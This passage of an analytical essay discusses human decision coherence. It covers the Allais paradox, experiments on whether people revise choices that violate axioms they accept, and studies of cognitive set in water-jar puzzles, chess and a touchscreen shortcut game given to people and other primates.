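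The difficulty comes partly from two meanings of "judge". In the first, a person's judgement is whichever bid wins and so settles what she does. Nobody can then fail to act on her judgement, and akrasia in the ordinary sense is impossible. In the second, her judgement is the conclusion she would accept on reflection if someone explained her behaviour to her, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's test. The winning bid need not match that conclusion. A person who scrolls while telling herself to stop is, in this second sense, failing to do what she judges best, and Sotala has explained her incoherence without removing it.

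To test his account, we would have to measure the bids before seeing the behaviour. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did something similar when they asked students how much they liked each reward before testing whether they still pressed for it. With Eric, a researcher could ask how likely he thinks it is that people will be angry if he refuses, then arrange for him to refuse several small requests without any bad result. If his fear falls and he begins to refuse larger requests, that supports the claim that a prediction of danger was holding him back, though it doesn't show that the prediction belonged to a subagent.

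A subagent should also look for another route when someone blocks the first. Suppose a woman keeps checking her phone in the evenings although she says that she would rather not, and she agrees to lock it in a drawer. The accounts make different predictions about what will happen:

| Account | What we should see |
|---|---|
| A protector uses the phone to keep a painful feeling away | She turns to some other distraction, such as food or television, until someone deals with the feeling |
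| The checking is a strict habit | She reaches for the phone when the usual cue appears, even if there is nothing on it she wants, but doesn't look for a substitute |
| She discounts hyperbolically | She gladly agrees in the morning to lock the phone away that evening, but refuses if asked when she is about to use it |
| She is weak-willed in Holton's sense | If asked as she picks it up, she says that looking is all right this time |

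Some of these predictions overlap. A doer in Thaler and Shefrin's model would also refuse to lock the phone away at the last moment, and boredom could send her to the television without any protector. To separate boredom from a painful feeling, a researcher could give her something interesting to do that leaves the feeling unchanged. If she still looked for a distraction, the protector would be the better explanation.

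There may also be no measurable reason for her to keep using the phone. She might expect no pleasure from it, fear nothing if she put it down, have time to think, and say throughout that she wanted to stop. If she still carried on, she would be incoherent, and it would be wrong to say that her mind as a whole had judged it better to continue.

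## Do people change choices that break a rule they accept?

Someone who keeps scrolling against her own advice may not be breaking any general rule she has in mind. An experimenter can make the conflict explicit by finding people who accept a rule of choice, showing them that their own choices break it, and letting them change whatever they like. This comes closer to testing the revision definition of coherence than a study of habits does.

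### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that lead many people to violate the independence axiom. Leonard Savage discussed them in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using dollars. The first choice is between

- A: $500,000 for certain;
- B: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

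- C: an 11% chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing;
- D: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A because it guarantees a win, and D because its prize is five times as large as C's and almost as likely to be won.

No expected utility maximiser can prefer both. If nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000),

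and therefore that 0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000). Preferring D to C means exactly the reverse.

Savage admitted that he too had first preferred A and D. He then imagined that a lottery with 100 numbered tickets would decide the result:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
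| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give Savage no reason to prefer either option in a pair. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. He decided that he would rather have $500,000 than a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, so he kept A and changed his second choice from D to C. He wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error". He was following the sure-thing principle, which is that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is.

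The table shows that choosing both A and D conflicts with the principle, but not which choice to change. Savage could equally have kept D and switched from A to B. Someone else might reject the principle. If she chooses B and draws ticket 1, she has given up a certain $500,000, but if she chooses D and draws it, she had probably expected to win nothing anyway. If she wants to avoid the regret of giving up a certain win, leaving with nothing is worse for her after B than after D, so she has a reason to choose A and D.

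### Arguments on both sides

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether Savage's reasoning would persuade other people. Participants made choices like those Allais posed, read arguments for and against the principle, and could then choose again. Few changed their choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) note in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. But only 29 people took part, and the prizes were imaginary.

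Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the study with real payments and a much larger sample in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), and published further evidence in 2025. Their participants read statements challenging the choices they had just made, but often kept them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that in both the original study and the 2024 one, a systematic pattern of violations appeared only after people had read the arguments. Reflection can evidently lead people away from the axiom as well as towards it. For example, someone who had chosen A and C without much thought might read about the regret of losing a certain prize and switch to D.

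These studies measured how people respond to arguments about a particular choice, but not whether they had accepted the principle as a general rule. Someone who never accepted it can keep A and D without breaking any rule they accept.

### Paying people to state their rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They used transitivity, independence and four other axioms:

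- Irrelevant alternatives: if you take a lottery from a set of three, you also take it when one of the other two is missing.
- Stochastic dominance: you take a lottery if, for every sum of money, it gives you at least as good a chance of winning more than that sum.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both of them doesn't change your choice. This is close to Savage's principle.
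- Consistency: you make the same choice every time the same pair of lotteries comes up.

The students saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. They knew only that the lotteries would pay between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to choose for themselves.

Accepting or declining a rule could affect the students' pay. At the end of the session, a dice roll picked one decision to pay out. If it picked transitivity, the student would make two choices, say black over grey and grey over white. She would then automatically get the black lottery instead of the white one if she had accepted the rule, or choose between them herself if she had declined it. A student who thought a rule would sometimes give her the wrong lottery had a reason to decline it. One who expected to follow the rule anyway could accept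 or decline, so declining doesn't prove that she disagreed with it.

People might accept any rule that comes from a researcher, or accept rules to save themselves the trouble of choosing. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added six control axioms, each of which reversed the conclusion of a real one. The control for transitivity was that if you take black over grey and grey over white, you take white over black. They also mixed in six meaningless rules to make the students less likely to notice that each real axiom was paired with its reverse.

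Between 82% and 90% of students accepted each real axiom, but only 5% to 15% accepted each control. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% accepted all six axioms and 64.5% accepted none of the controls. About 39% did both. So most students distinguished sensible rules from silly ones, though many did so imperfectly.

### Showing them the conflict

Next the students chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to trip people up. One pair tested stochastic dominance:

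| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| Second lottery | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

The second lottery is better, although a student who compares the two column by column will notice that the first pays $16 where the second pays only $3. If each lottery has 100 tickets, arranged from the lowest prize to the highest, five tickets pay $2 in the first and $3 in the second, five pay $16 in the first and $19 in the second, and the other ninety pay the same in both. Even so, 55 of the students who had accepted the dominance rule chose the first lottery.

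Another test was a small version of the earlier choice between $1 million and $3 million. Students chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50. They also chose between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50, which are the same prizes with each chance of winning divided by four.

Accepting an axiom didn't help students follow it. Those who had accepted one violated it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it violated it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

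In the last stage, the students saw each conflict on the screen, with their lottery choices beside the rule they had accepted. For example, a student might have chosen a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a 20% chance of $7 was also available, but chosen the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery was not available. The screen also explained which choices would have followed from the rule. The students could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

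Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded 468 conflicts with the six axioms. The last four columns give the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Kept both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
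| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |

When students resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and an axiom they accepted, they were almost four times as likely to change the choices as to drop the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by the students' own standards, but they don't claim this of violations in general.

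The overall figures depend heavily on dominance, which had four questions and produced 41% of the conflicts. If each axiom had equal weight, the share of conflicts that ended in changed lottery choices would rise from 47% to about 57%. The differences between axioms are more informative than either average. Students usually corrected themselves when the rule was simple, but did so much less often when it involved dominance or independence, the axiom Allais and Savage were arguing about.

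### Revising to fit a silly rule

In 124 cases, students made lottery choices that conflicted with a control axiom they had accepted. When they resolved the conflict by making the two agree, they dropped the axiom 64% of the time and changed their choices 36% of the time. With the real axioms, they changed their choices 79% of the time. Students who had accepted both a real axiom and its opposite, the control, also saw the two side by side. When they dropped just one, it was nearly always the control.

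This is good evidence that students weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. The evidence for independence alone is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment online with 500 people, testing only independence and its opposite, which served as the control. Three-quarters of them accepted independence and a quarter accepted its opposite. But when people's lottery choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Their other responses were also similar. So we can't treat a revision in favour of independence as proof that someone recognised an error, because people revised just as readily in favour of a rule that makes no sense.

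Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, looked for the same problem in the other axioms. After confirming that the original data and code gave the published results, they reanalysed the data so that a student with many conflicts over one axiom didn't count several times, and compared each axiom with its own control. Overall, students revised their lottery choices more often for the real axioms than for the controls, but the difference was reliable only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. With the original statistical method, it was also reliable for branch independence.

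Bayle and colleagues go further and say that their analyses do not support the idea that people see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. That is fair for independence, where the online sample was large. It is less convincing for consistency. Students changed their lottery choices in 79% of the conflicts with the real axiom, but there were only seven conflicts with the control, and a comparison that small can easily miss a real difference.

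Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives, with 451 people. The original experiment used the same choice between two lotteries in all four tests of this axiom, so a single mistake could produce as many as four violations. They varied the lotteries to reduce this problem. People who had accepted and broken the real rule removed an average of 21% of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the control. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion, but the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory, and most violations remained.

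The sample was also less discerning. Of the 451 participants, 78% accepted the real rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Since the two rules always give opposite answers, these people can't have understood both rules and wanted to follow both.

### What does "roughly 70%" measure?

Herweg and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They report that roughly 70% of axiom violations are intentional and 30% are mistakes, counting only behaviour they consider clear enough to classify.

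Their experiment in Bonn covered stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that treats two lotteries as the same if they give the same chances of the same prizes. The researchers left out control axioms because they thought silly rules might make the ordinary ones look better than they are. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Students looked at all their choices related to an axiom together and could revise any of them, including those that fitted the axiom.

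The researchers also showed students what each lottery would pay in the same circumstances. In one question, a random number from 1 to 100 determined the prizes:

| | 18% of numbers | 20% of numbers | 42% of numbers | 20% of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%, so the first dominates the second. A student might still prefer the second to avoid regret, because if she takes the first and the number falls in the last column, she gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30.

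In the revised version of the article, Herweg and colleagues (2026) classify 948 patterns of behaviour, one for each combination of 237 students and four axioms. They call a violation a mistake if the student ended up endorsing the axiom and changed her lottery choices so that none violated it. They call it intentional if she ended up not endorsing the axiom and still violated it. Of the 948 patterns, 59% contained no violation and another 16% were too ambiguous to classify. The remaining 25%, or 240 patterns, consisted of 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes. The 70% figure is the share of these 240 that were intentional.

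Their figures imply that students initially violated an axiom in 380 of the 948 patterns. Of these violations, 44% were intentional by this definition, 19% were mistakes and 37% were neither.

The headline figure that 52% of people reject the normative value of the axioms is based on the 107 students whom the researchers could classify. Of these, 55 violated at least one axiom intentionally and violated none by mistake. Those 55 were 23% of the 237 students who took part.

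It also takes less for a violation to count as intentional than as a mistake. A student who declined an axiom at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, but a violation counts as a mistake only if the student changed at least one lottery choice. In about 90% of all patterns, students kept their original opinion of the axiom. Herweg and colleagues considered whether tiredness could explain their result. They respond that intentional violators changed their opinion of the axiom in 29% of cases, compared with 3% for students who made mistakes. This shows that some intentional violators were paying attention, but most still kept their original opinion.

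Humphrey and Kruse criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck for leaving out people who declined an axiom at the start, since these are the people most likely to violate it on purpose. The criticism is right if we want to know whether an axiom is a good standard for everyone. But we have to start with people who accept a rule to find out whether they correct choices that break it.

Herweg and colleagues repeated their analysis for this group. The share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom:

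| Axiom | All students | Students who had accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Among students who had accepted dominance, about seven in eight clear violations of it were mistakes. For the other three axioms, the numbers of mistakes and intentional violations did not differ significantly.

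The choice of whom to count doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In the 2024 version, Herweg and colleagues also applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to another 112 students, who saw the lotteries in the same format as the students in Ohio. The students kept both the axiom and their choices in 52% of the 95 conflicts, dropped the axiom in 36%, and changed their lottery choices in 11%. For the same four axioms, the figures in Ohio were 38%, 14% and 44%.

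The two experiments still differed in their lotteries, diagrams, language, wording and procedure for revising, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But people's willingness to give up an axiom evidently depends a good deal on how an experimenter presents it.

### Revising without seeing a rule

Several teams have shown people the same choices again, or let them revise their earlier answers, without mentioning a rule. According to Herweg and colleagues, people's choices on the whole became more consistent with expected utility. Deference to an axiom can't easily explain this change, since participants weren't shown one.

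Nielsen and Rehbeck object that such a study can't show which answer is better. A person might change her mind because she has thought more carefully, or because she was nearly indifferent and chose differently the second time. The second answer counts as a correction only if we have some other reason to trust it.

In *Reconsidering risk aversion* (2021), Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people to make risky decisions about retirement savings and described each decision in several ways. One description might give the overall chance of each result, and another might divide the same risk into stages. For instance, a one-in-four chance of making an investment that succeeds four times in five is a one-in-five chance of success overall. If people's answers differed between descriptions, the researchers pointed this out and let them reconsider, without stating the axiom under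 which the answers should agree. On average, people revised their choices in the direction that independence requires.

This is better evidence for independence than the conflicts in Ohio, because no one had told the participants that a rule was involved. It also helps reconcile the results, since a person may accept that two descriptions of the same risk should get the same answer and still refuse to change her Allais choices when someone presents the case for regret. However, pointing out that two answers differ may suggest that the answers should match.

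### Recognising an error or giving way?

Nielsen and Rehbeck offer several reasons to think that their students were not just deferring to authority. The students saw rules they had chosen themselves, written in the same neutral language whether the rules were sensible or silly. They could remove the conflict by dropping the rule as easily as by changing a lottery choice. In Slovic and Tversky's study, few people changed their choices even when the experimenters explained the violation.

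Some students were also willing to pay for the chance to reconsider. Before the last stage, students ranked the axioms they had accepted against an extra dollar. For each axiom, between 43% and 48% preferred having their revised choices count to getting the dollar. Politeness seems an unlikely reason to give up money, but some students may also have done so because they expected the revised choices to earn them more.

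Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless suspected that the study pushed students towards accepting the rules. Stating a plausible rule gives people a reason to accept it, and the students in Ohio saw no argument against it. The controls can't exclude this pressure, because a student who feels she ought to agree with sensible rules will accept transitivity and reject its opposite.

The online experiment on independence gives the suspicion some support. Participants answered puzzles that tempt people to give a quick but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. If participants revised their choices because they understood the axiom better, we might have expected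 those who are good at such puzzles to favour it more strongly.

People who revised their lottery choices also made their first click sooner than those who dropped the axiom, after an average of 28 seconds rather than 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had a stronger preference for following the axiom. They also quote a participant who changed every inconsistent choice back to match the rule and said these were the choices that had "troubled me most". For someone like this, the rule is a useful way to decide when she doesn't know what she wants, but her first choice wasn't necessarily wrong.

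### Incoherence or a different goal?

A student who changes her lottery choices to fit an axiom she accepts does what the revision definition requires. If she drops the axiom instead, she may be just as coherent, because she accepted it as an abstract diagram and has now found a case where following it doesn't give her what she wants. Only the students who kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it look incoherent, and even they may have had good reasons.

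Students who kept both an axiom and the choices that broke it may not have understood the conflict. They did this most often when the axiom involved mixtures of lotteries, as independence, branch independence and dominance do in Nielsen and Rehbeck's diagrams. Bayle and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when they see it on the screen. They also suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting the axiom. These explanations conflict, because a person who can't see that her choices break a rule isn't breaking it on principle, and she isn't incoherent under the revision definition either.

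Students may also have treated the axiom as a rule with exceptions. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued that a preference for a general rule can conflict with a preference in a particular case, and that a person need not permanently give up either. This argument is a weaker defence of the Ohio students, who were told to accept only rules that would always be best for them.

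Another possibility is that the participants didn't care which lottery they got. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested consistency using pairs of lotteries that people find almost equally good, and their experiment couldn't detect indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries, or has a preferential gap, loses nothing by choosing differently the second time.

Indifference also makes some of the intentional violations in Bonn look less deliberate. In the further group of 112 students, the two questions that tested consistency were identical, because the format didn't show how the prizes matched up. Regret therefore can't have given students a reason to answer them differently, yet 71% of the clear violations of consistency in that group counted as intentional. Many of these students may just have had no strong preference and seen no need for a rule to settle the choice, and were probably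 not defending another principle against consistency.

Avoiding regret could have been a real goal for students in the main Bonn experiment, but the results don't show that it was. The researchers expected more violations when a table made missed prizes obvious than when they described the same lotteries in words, but they found no systematic difference. A better test would be to tell half the students that they will never learn what the other lottery would have paid. If those students were choosing the dominated lottery to avoid regret, they should then stop choosing it.

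Keeping both a rule and a choice that breaks it looks most like incoherence when the rule is stochastic dominance, because the lottery it rules out is worse for anyone who just wants more money. When the further group in Bonn saw the prizes in a plain list that made the better lottery obvious, nobody violated dominance. In Ohio, where the lists were designed to hide the better lottery, students kept both the rule and the worse lottery in 49% of conflicts, even after an explanation.

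But students had little reason to revise their choices. In the example with $16 and $3, the better lottery was worth only 20 cents more on average, and the experimenters paid for one decision out of more than fifty, so changing the choice gained a student less than a cent on average. Students also seemed to get tired of revising. Having to pay a dollar to choose for themselves led them to accept more rules and so face more conflicts. They then left in place 33% of the first conflicts they saw for each axiom and 65% of the last. A student who keeps a choice because reconsidering it isn't worth a cent to her is still pursuing her goals.

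## Why do people keep a familiar method when a shorter one is in view?

In the experiments on axioms, a screen showed students that their choices broke a rule before they decided whether to change anything. In ordinary life, people usually have to spot a better method for themselves. Already having a method that works can make this harder, as the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942.

He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three imaginary jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. One solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves

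127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

Several problems in a row had the same solution, B − A − 2C. In the next problem, jars A, B and C had capacities of 23, 49 and 3, and the target was 20. The formula still works, because 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but it is quicker to fill A and then fill C from it, because 23 − 3 is also 20.

Psychologists call the tendency to reuse a familiar method when a more efficient one is available cognitive set, or the Einstellung effect. *Differences in Cognitive Flexibility Within the Primate Lineage and Across Human Cultures* (Pope, 2018) reports that between 70% and 100% of people who had practised the formula went on using it, depending on the group. In a comparison group without the practice, virtually everyone used the simpler method, according to the encyclopedia article *Einstellung effect*.

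Some extra pouring does little harm, but the formula could also stop people from solving a problem at all. Suppose jars A, B and C hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The formula gives 42, while A − C gives 25. When Luchins set a problem that only the simpler method could solve, many people who had practised the formula said it was insoluble (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*). People who saw only that problem solved it quickly.

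A warning helped people who had practised the formula. When experimenters told them "Don't be blind", over half used the simplest solution to the remaining problems. The warning contained no information about the jars, so these people had been able to find the solution all along. In a 1950 study that Pope describes, people still used the formula when they handled real jars of water. *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) found that more practice with the formula makes people do worse.

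### Looking for a faster mate

Someone who keeps using the formula may not be looking for anything better. Bilalić and his colleagues avoided this doubt by asking expert chess players to find the shortest win in a position. White could win with a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know, or with a less familiar three-move sequence. Both began with the same queen check and diverged at White's second move. Every player soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter.

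| Level | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move mate |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 5 | 50% |
| Master | 4 | 18% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% |

The players who had failed then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which made the smothered mate impossible. All of them found the three-move mate.

To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave weaker players only this altered position. Among players two standard deviations above average, 63% found the mate, compared with 13% of those one standard deviation above and none of the average players. So International Masters who could see the familiar mate did about as well as players three standard deviations below them who couldn't. In a game between the two, the weaker player would have almost no chance of winning.

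In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded where two groups of Candidate Masters looked, giving one group the original position and the other the altered position. Nobody in the first group found the three-move mate, and everybody in the second group did. The first group said they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate.

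The familiar idea still distracted players even when it no longer worked. Experts who had first seen the original position took an average of 78 seconds to solve the altered one, compared with 37 seconds for experts of similar strength who had not seen the original.

A familiar idea seems to hold people's attention mainly when it is good enough. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) compared positions where the familiar move was good but not the best with positions where it was a blunder. When the move was good, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, though some experts gradually looked away and found the best move. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

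### Coherent players who miss the best move

None of the Candidate Masters recognised the three-move mate, so settling for the five-move mate was not incoherent under the revision definition. They would presumably have switched at once if someone had shown them the shorter one.

They wanted to find a better strategy and thought they were looking for one, unlike the man who throws away his bank statements unopened, but the strategy they already had influenced what they looked at. An agent can therefore be coherent under the revision definition and still regularly miss improvements, especially when its present strategy works fairly well. Its belief that it has searched properly is weak evidence that it has.

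The players do worse on Gilboa and Schmeidler's test. Chess players can see the whole position, so showing a player the three-move mate adds only analysis, not new facts. If the player then wants to change the answer, the original answer was irrational by that test.

### A shortcut that baboons take

The three-move mate takes some effort to find. Pope and several colleagues wanted to see what people do when the better method is obvious. They designed a game that needs no language or arithmetic, so that they could also give it to other primates.

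A touchscreen has four positions. Two squares flash red, one after the other, for 150 milliseconds each. The player has to touch those positions in the same order. A blue triangle then appears in one of the other positions, and touching it earns a reward. Once players have learned this three-step sequence, the researchers mix in trials where the triangle is visible from the start. In these trials, players can either touch both squares first or touch the triangle immediately, and the reward is the same.

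*Baboons (Papio papio), but not humans, break cognitive set* (Pope, Meguerditchian and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 baboons in France and 104 people aged 7 to 68 who were visiting a zoo in Atlanta. *Optional-switch cognitive flexibility in primates* (Pope, Fagot and colleagues, 2020) added 10 chimpanzees.

| Players | Number | Training trials | Use of the shortcut when available |
|---|---|---|---|
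| Baboons | 15 | 12,945 (mean) | Almost always, from the first opportunity |
| Chimpanzees | 10 | 17,960 (median) | All used it in more than 5% of trials, and two used it every time |
| Zoo visitors | 104 | 35 (mean) | 21 used it in more than 5% of trials, and 7 in more than half |

The baboons used the full three-step sequence in only 3 of the 1,790 shortcut trials they got right. The chimpanzees varied much more, and some began the sequence but then skipped the second square. The chimpanzees were hard to train, and the researchers eventually lowered the accuracy they required. Some chimpanzees may have given up the sequence easily because they had never learned it well.

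Baboons may have taken the shortcut without recognising it as a better strategy. In the last stage of their training, which took an average of 1,574 trials, touching the triangle came just before the food. A baboon that had learned to touch a triangle whenever it saw one would take the shortcut the first time it was available. This may also be why so much practice didn't produce cognitive set in baboons, although practice strengthens it in people. Pope suggests that people, who can put the rule into words after a few trials, learn it more firmly than animals that need thousands.

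We also can't conclude that monkeys are more flexible than people in general, because experiments have often found that captive primates stick to familiar methods. One proposed explanation, described in *Fairly flexible* (Russell, Buckley and colleagues, 2025), is that the animals couldn't see how the equipment worked. Understanding the equipment matters less in the triangle game, because the object that brings the reward is on the screen.

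### Does memory make the difference?

The three-step sequence requires a player to remember which squares flashed and in what order, but the shortcut requires no memory. Baboons appear to hold fewer things in working memory than people do, so they had more to gain from the shortcut. One seven-year-old in a pilot test said he liked having the triangle there already because he didn't have to remember the squares.

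Watzek, Pope and Brosnan tested this explanation with an easier version of the game in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* (2019). One square had stripes and the other had dots, and both stayed on the screen until the player selected them. They recruited 60 students, 22 capuchin monkeys and 7 rhesus monkeys. They predicted that the monkeys would stick to the learned sequence more, as people do, because the sequence no longer strained their memory.

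But both kinds of monkey took the shortcut significantly more often than the students and began using it significantly earlier. The students used it more than people had in earlier studies, although the easier game should have given them less reason to.

This is evidence against memory as the main explanation, but comparing the students with the zoo visitors is risky. The students moved a cursor with arrow keys instead of touching a screen, and they had 96 chances to take the shortcut, whereas adults at the zoo had 48. Someone who is slow to discover the shortcut will use it more often in a longer session.

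Working memory may still have some influence. Watzek and colleagues cite a study of arithmetic problems in which people with more working memory tended to keep a complicated method, while people with less were better at adopting a simple one. Under stress, those with more working memory used the simple method as often as the others. People may keep a long method partly because they can manage it easily.

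### Do people see the triangle?

The chess players hardly looked at the squares they needed. If the same is true in the triangle game, people should fail to look at the triangle when it appears early. Pope tracked participants' eyes during 48 trials, then showed them a video and gave them another 48 trials. The video showed one group the shortcut and the other group the usual three steps.

Participants looked at the triangle before the video but kept touching the squares. After the video, those shown the shortcut were more likely to use it than those shown the three steps. Pope concludes that the participants had seen the triangle but had not understood that they could use it.

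We can't tell from the video exactly what they had failed to understand, because it showed them that touching the triangle works and also suggested that the researchers didn't mind. The eye movements don't rule out every kind of inattention, since a person can look at a shape without considering what to do with it.

Of the 104 zoo visitors, 50 used the shortcut at least once and received the usual reward, which was evidence that it worked. Only 7 of those 50 went on to use it in more than half of the trials. However, many of the others may have touched the triangle by accident, and may never have worked out why they were rewarded. In trials where the triangle was hidden, people touched its position too early about 1% of the time. If everyone made that mistake equally often, about a third of the visitors would have done so at least once during the shortcut trials.

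### Is the shortcut against the rules?

In pilot tests, the researchers asked people whether they had thought of touching the triangle directly. One said he hadn't seen a triangle. Another had tried it once, and a third answered, "I thought it was a trap".

The third answer is that some people may see the shortcut but think they aren't supposed to use it. They know they are in a scientific study, and the training has taught them to touch the squares first. If so, permission to use the shortcut should help more than making the triangle easier to see. The video fits this prediction, as does a comparison in which American participants used the shortcut more when Pope encouraged them to try new things.

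Imitation studies also find that when someone demonstrates how to get food out of a box and includes pointless steps, people tend to copy those steps, while chimpanzees leave them out. A person might copy them because she assumes the demonstrator had a reason. In the triangle game, the squares are necessary whenever the triangle is hidden, so it is reasonable to suspect that they still matter when it is visible.

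A belief that shortcuts are forbidden can't explain the chess results, because the researchers had asked for the shortest win. It also doesn't easily explain why people called a water-jar problem insoluble when one subtraction would have solved it. The warning "Don't be blind" could have worked either by drawing attention to other methods or by giving people permission to use them.

Whether we should call the behaviour incoherent also depends on why someone follows the rule. A zoo visitor who thinks the triangle is a trap has not recognised a better strategy. Another visitor may know that the triangle works but want to do the task as the researchers intended, so touching the squares serves her goal even though she earns her sticker more slowly. The revision definition counts neither visitor as incoherent. Someone who wanted only the reward, and knew that the shortcut was effective and allowed,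 would have neither of these reasons to keep touching the squares.

### Do schools teach people to follow the rule?

In school, pupils often apply one method to a page of similar problems. Pope suggests that Western schooling may therefore encourage cognitive set. If so, people with less of this schooling should be more willing to take the shortcut.

She compared Americans with the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in northern Namibia. The Himba were less susceptible to cognitive set. Their tendency to notice the details of a picture more than its overall shape did not account for their greater use of the shortcut, though it might have made the triangle easier to spot. Encouraging participants to try new things did not affect the Himba the way it affected the Americans.

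These results fit the schooling explanation but are far from proving it, because the two groups also differ in language, surroundings and familiarity with experiments. A better study would compare members of the same community who had spent different numbers of years at school.

The evidence on age is mixed. When Pope and colleagues counted only the first 48 trials for everyone at the zoo, children aged 7 to 10 were about three times as likely as adolescents, and 2.4 times as likely as adults, to use the shortcut in more than 5% of opportunities. That fits the idea that school gradually makes people more rigid, but adolescents were slightly less likely than adults to take the shortcut, even though they had spent less time at school than most adults. Children also have less working memory, so they may have been more eager to avoid remembering the squares. In Luchins's water-jar studies, schoolchildren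 seemed somewhat worse than adults at giving up the practised formula.

Schooling can't be the only source of this kind of rigidity either. People in remote communities also copy unnecessary steps. Shuar adolescents in Ecuadorian Amazonia, like people in Western countries, struggle to use a familiar object for an unfamiliar purpose.

### What does switching cost?

Changing methods takes effort. Psychologists measure this as a switch cost, the extra time or loss of accuracy when someone uses a different method from the one they just used. In the 2020 study, people had switch costs when they changed between the three-step sequence and the shortcut, but chimpanzees did not.

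Trials with a visible triangle came in random order among trials without one, so a player who took the shortcut had to keep changing methods. Always starting with the squares let a player treat every trial the same way, which could give people a reason to ignore the triangle.

The benefit of the shortcut was also small. If the two unnecessary touches take a second in total, someone who ignores the triangle 48 times loses 48 seconds. At the zoo, people also made mistakes in about 10% of these trials, and each mistake caused a three-second delay, which adds about 15 seconds. An adult would therefore waste only about a minute. The students in the easier game received course credit however they performed, while the monkeys got a food pellet for every correct response.

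If the difficulty of alternating between methods were the main obstacle, though, a video of the shortcut shouldn't have helped much, since participants still had to alternate afterwards. The video removed the need to find out whether the shortcut worked. A person who is getting nearly every trial right may not think that is worth investigating. If this explanation is right, people should look for shortcuts more often when the learned method is slower or the rewards for speed are larger. The experiments at the zoo did not vary the speed of the learned method or the rewards for speed.

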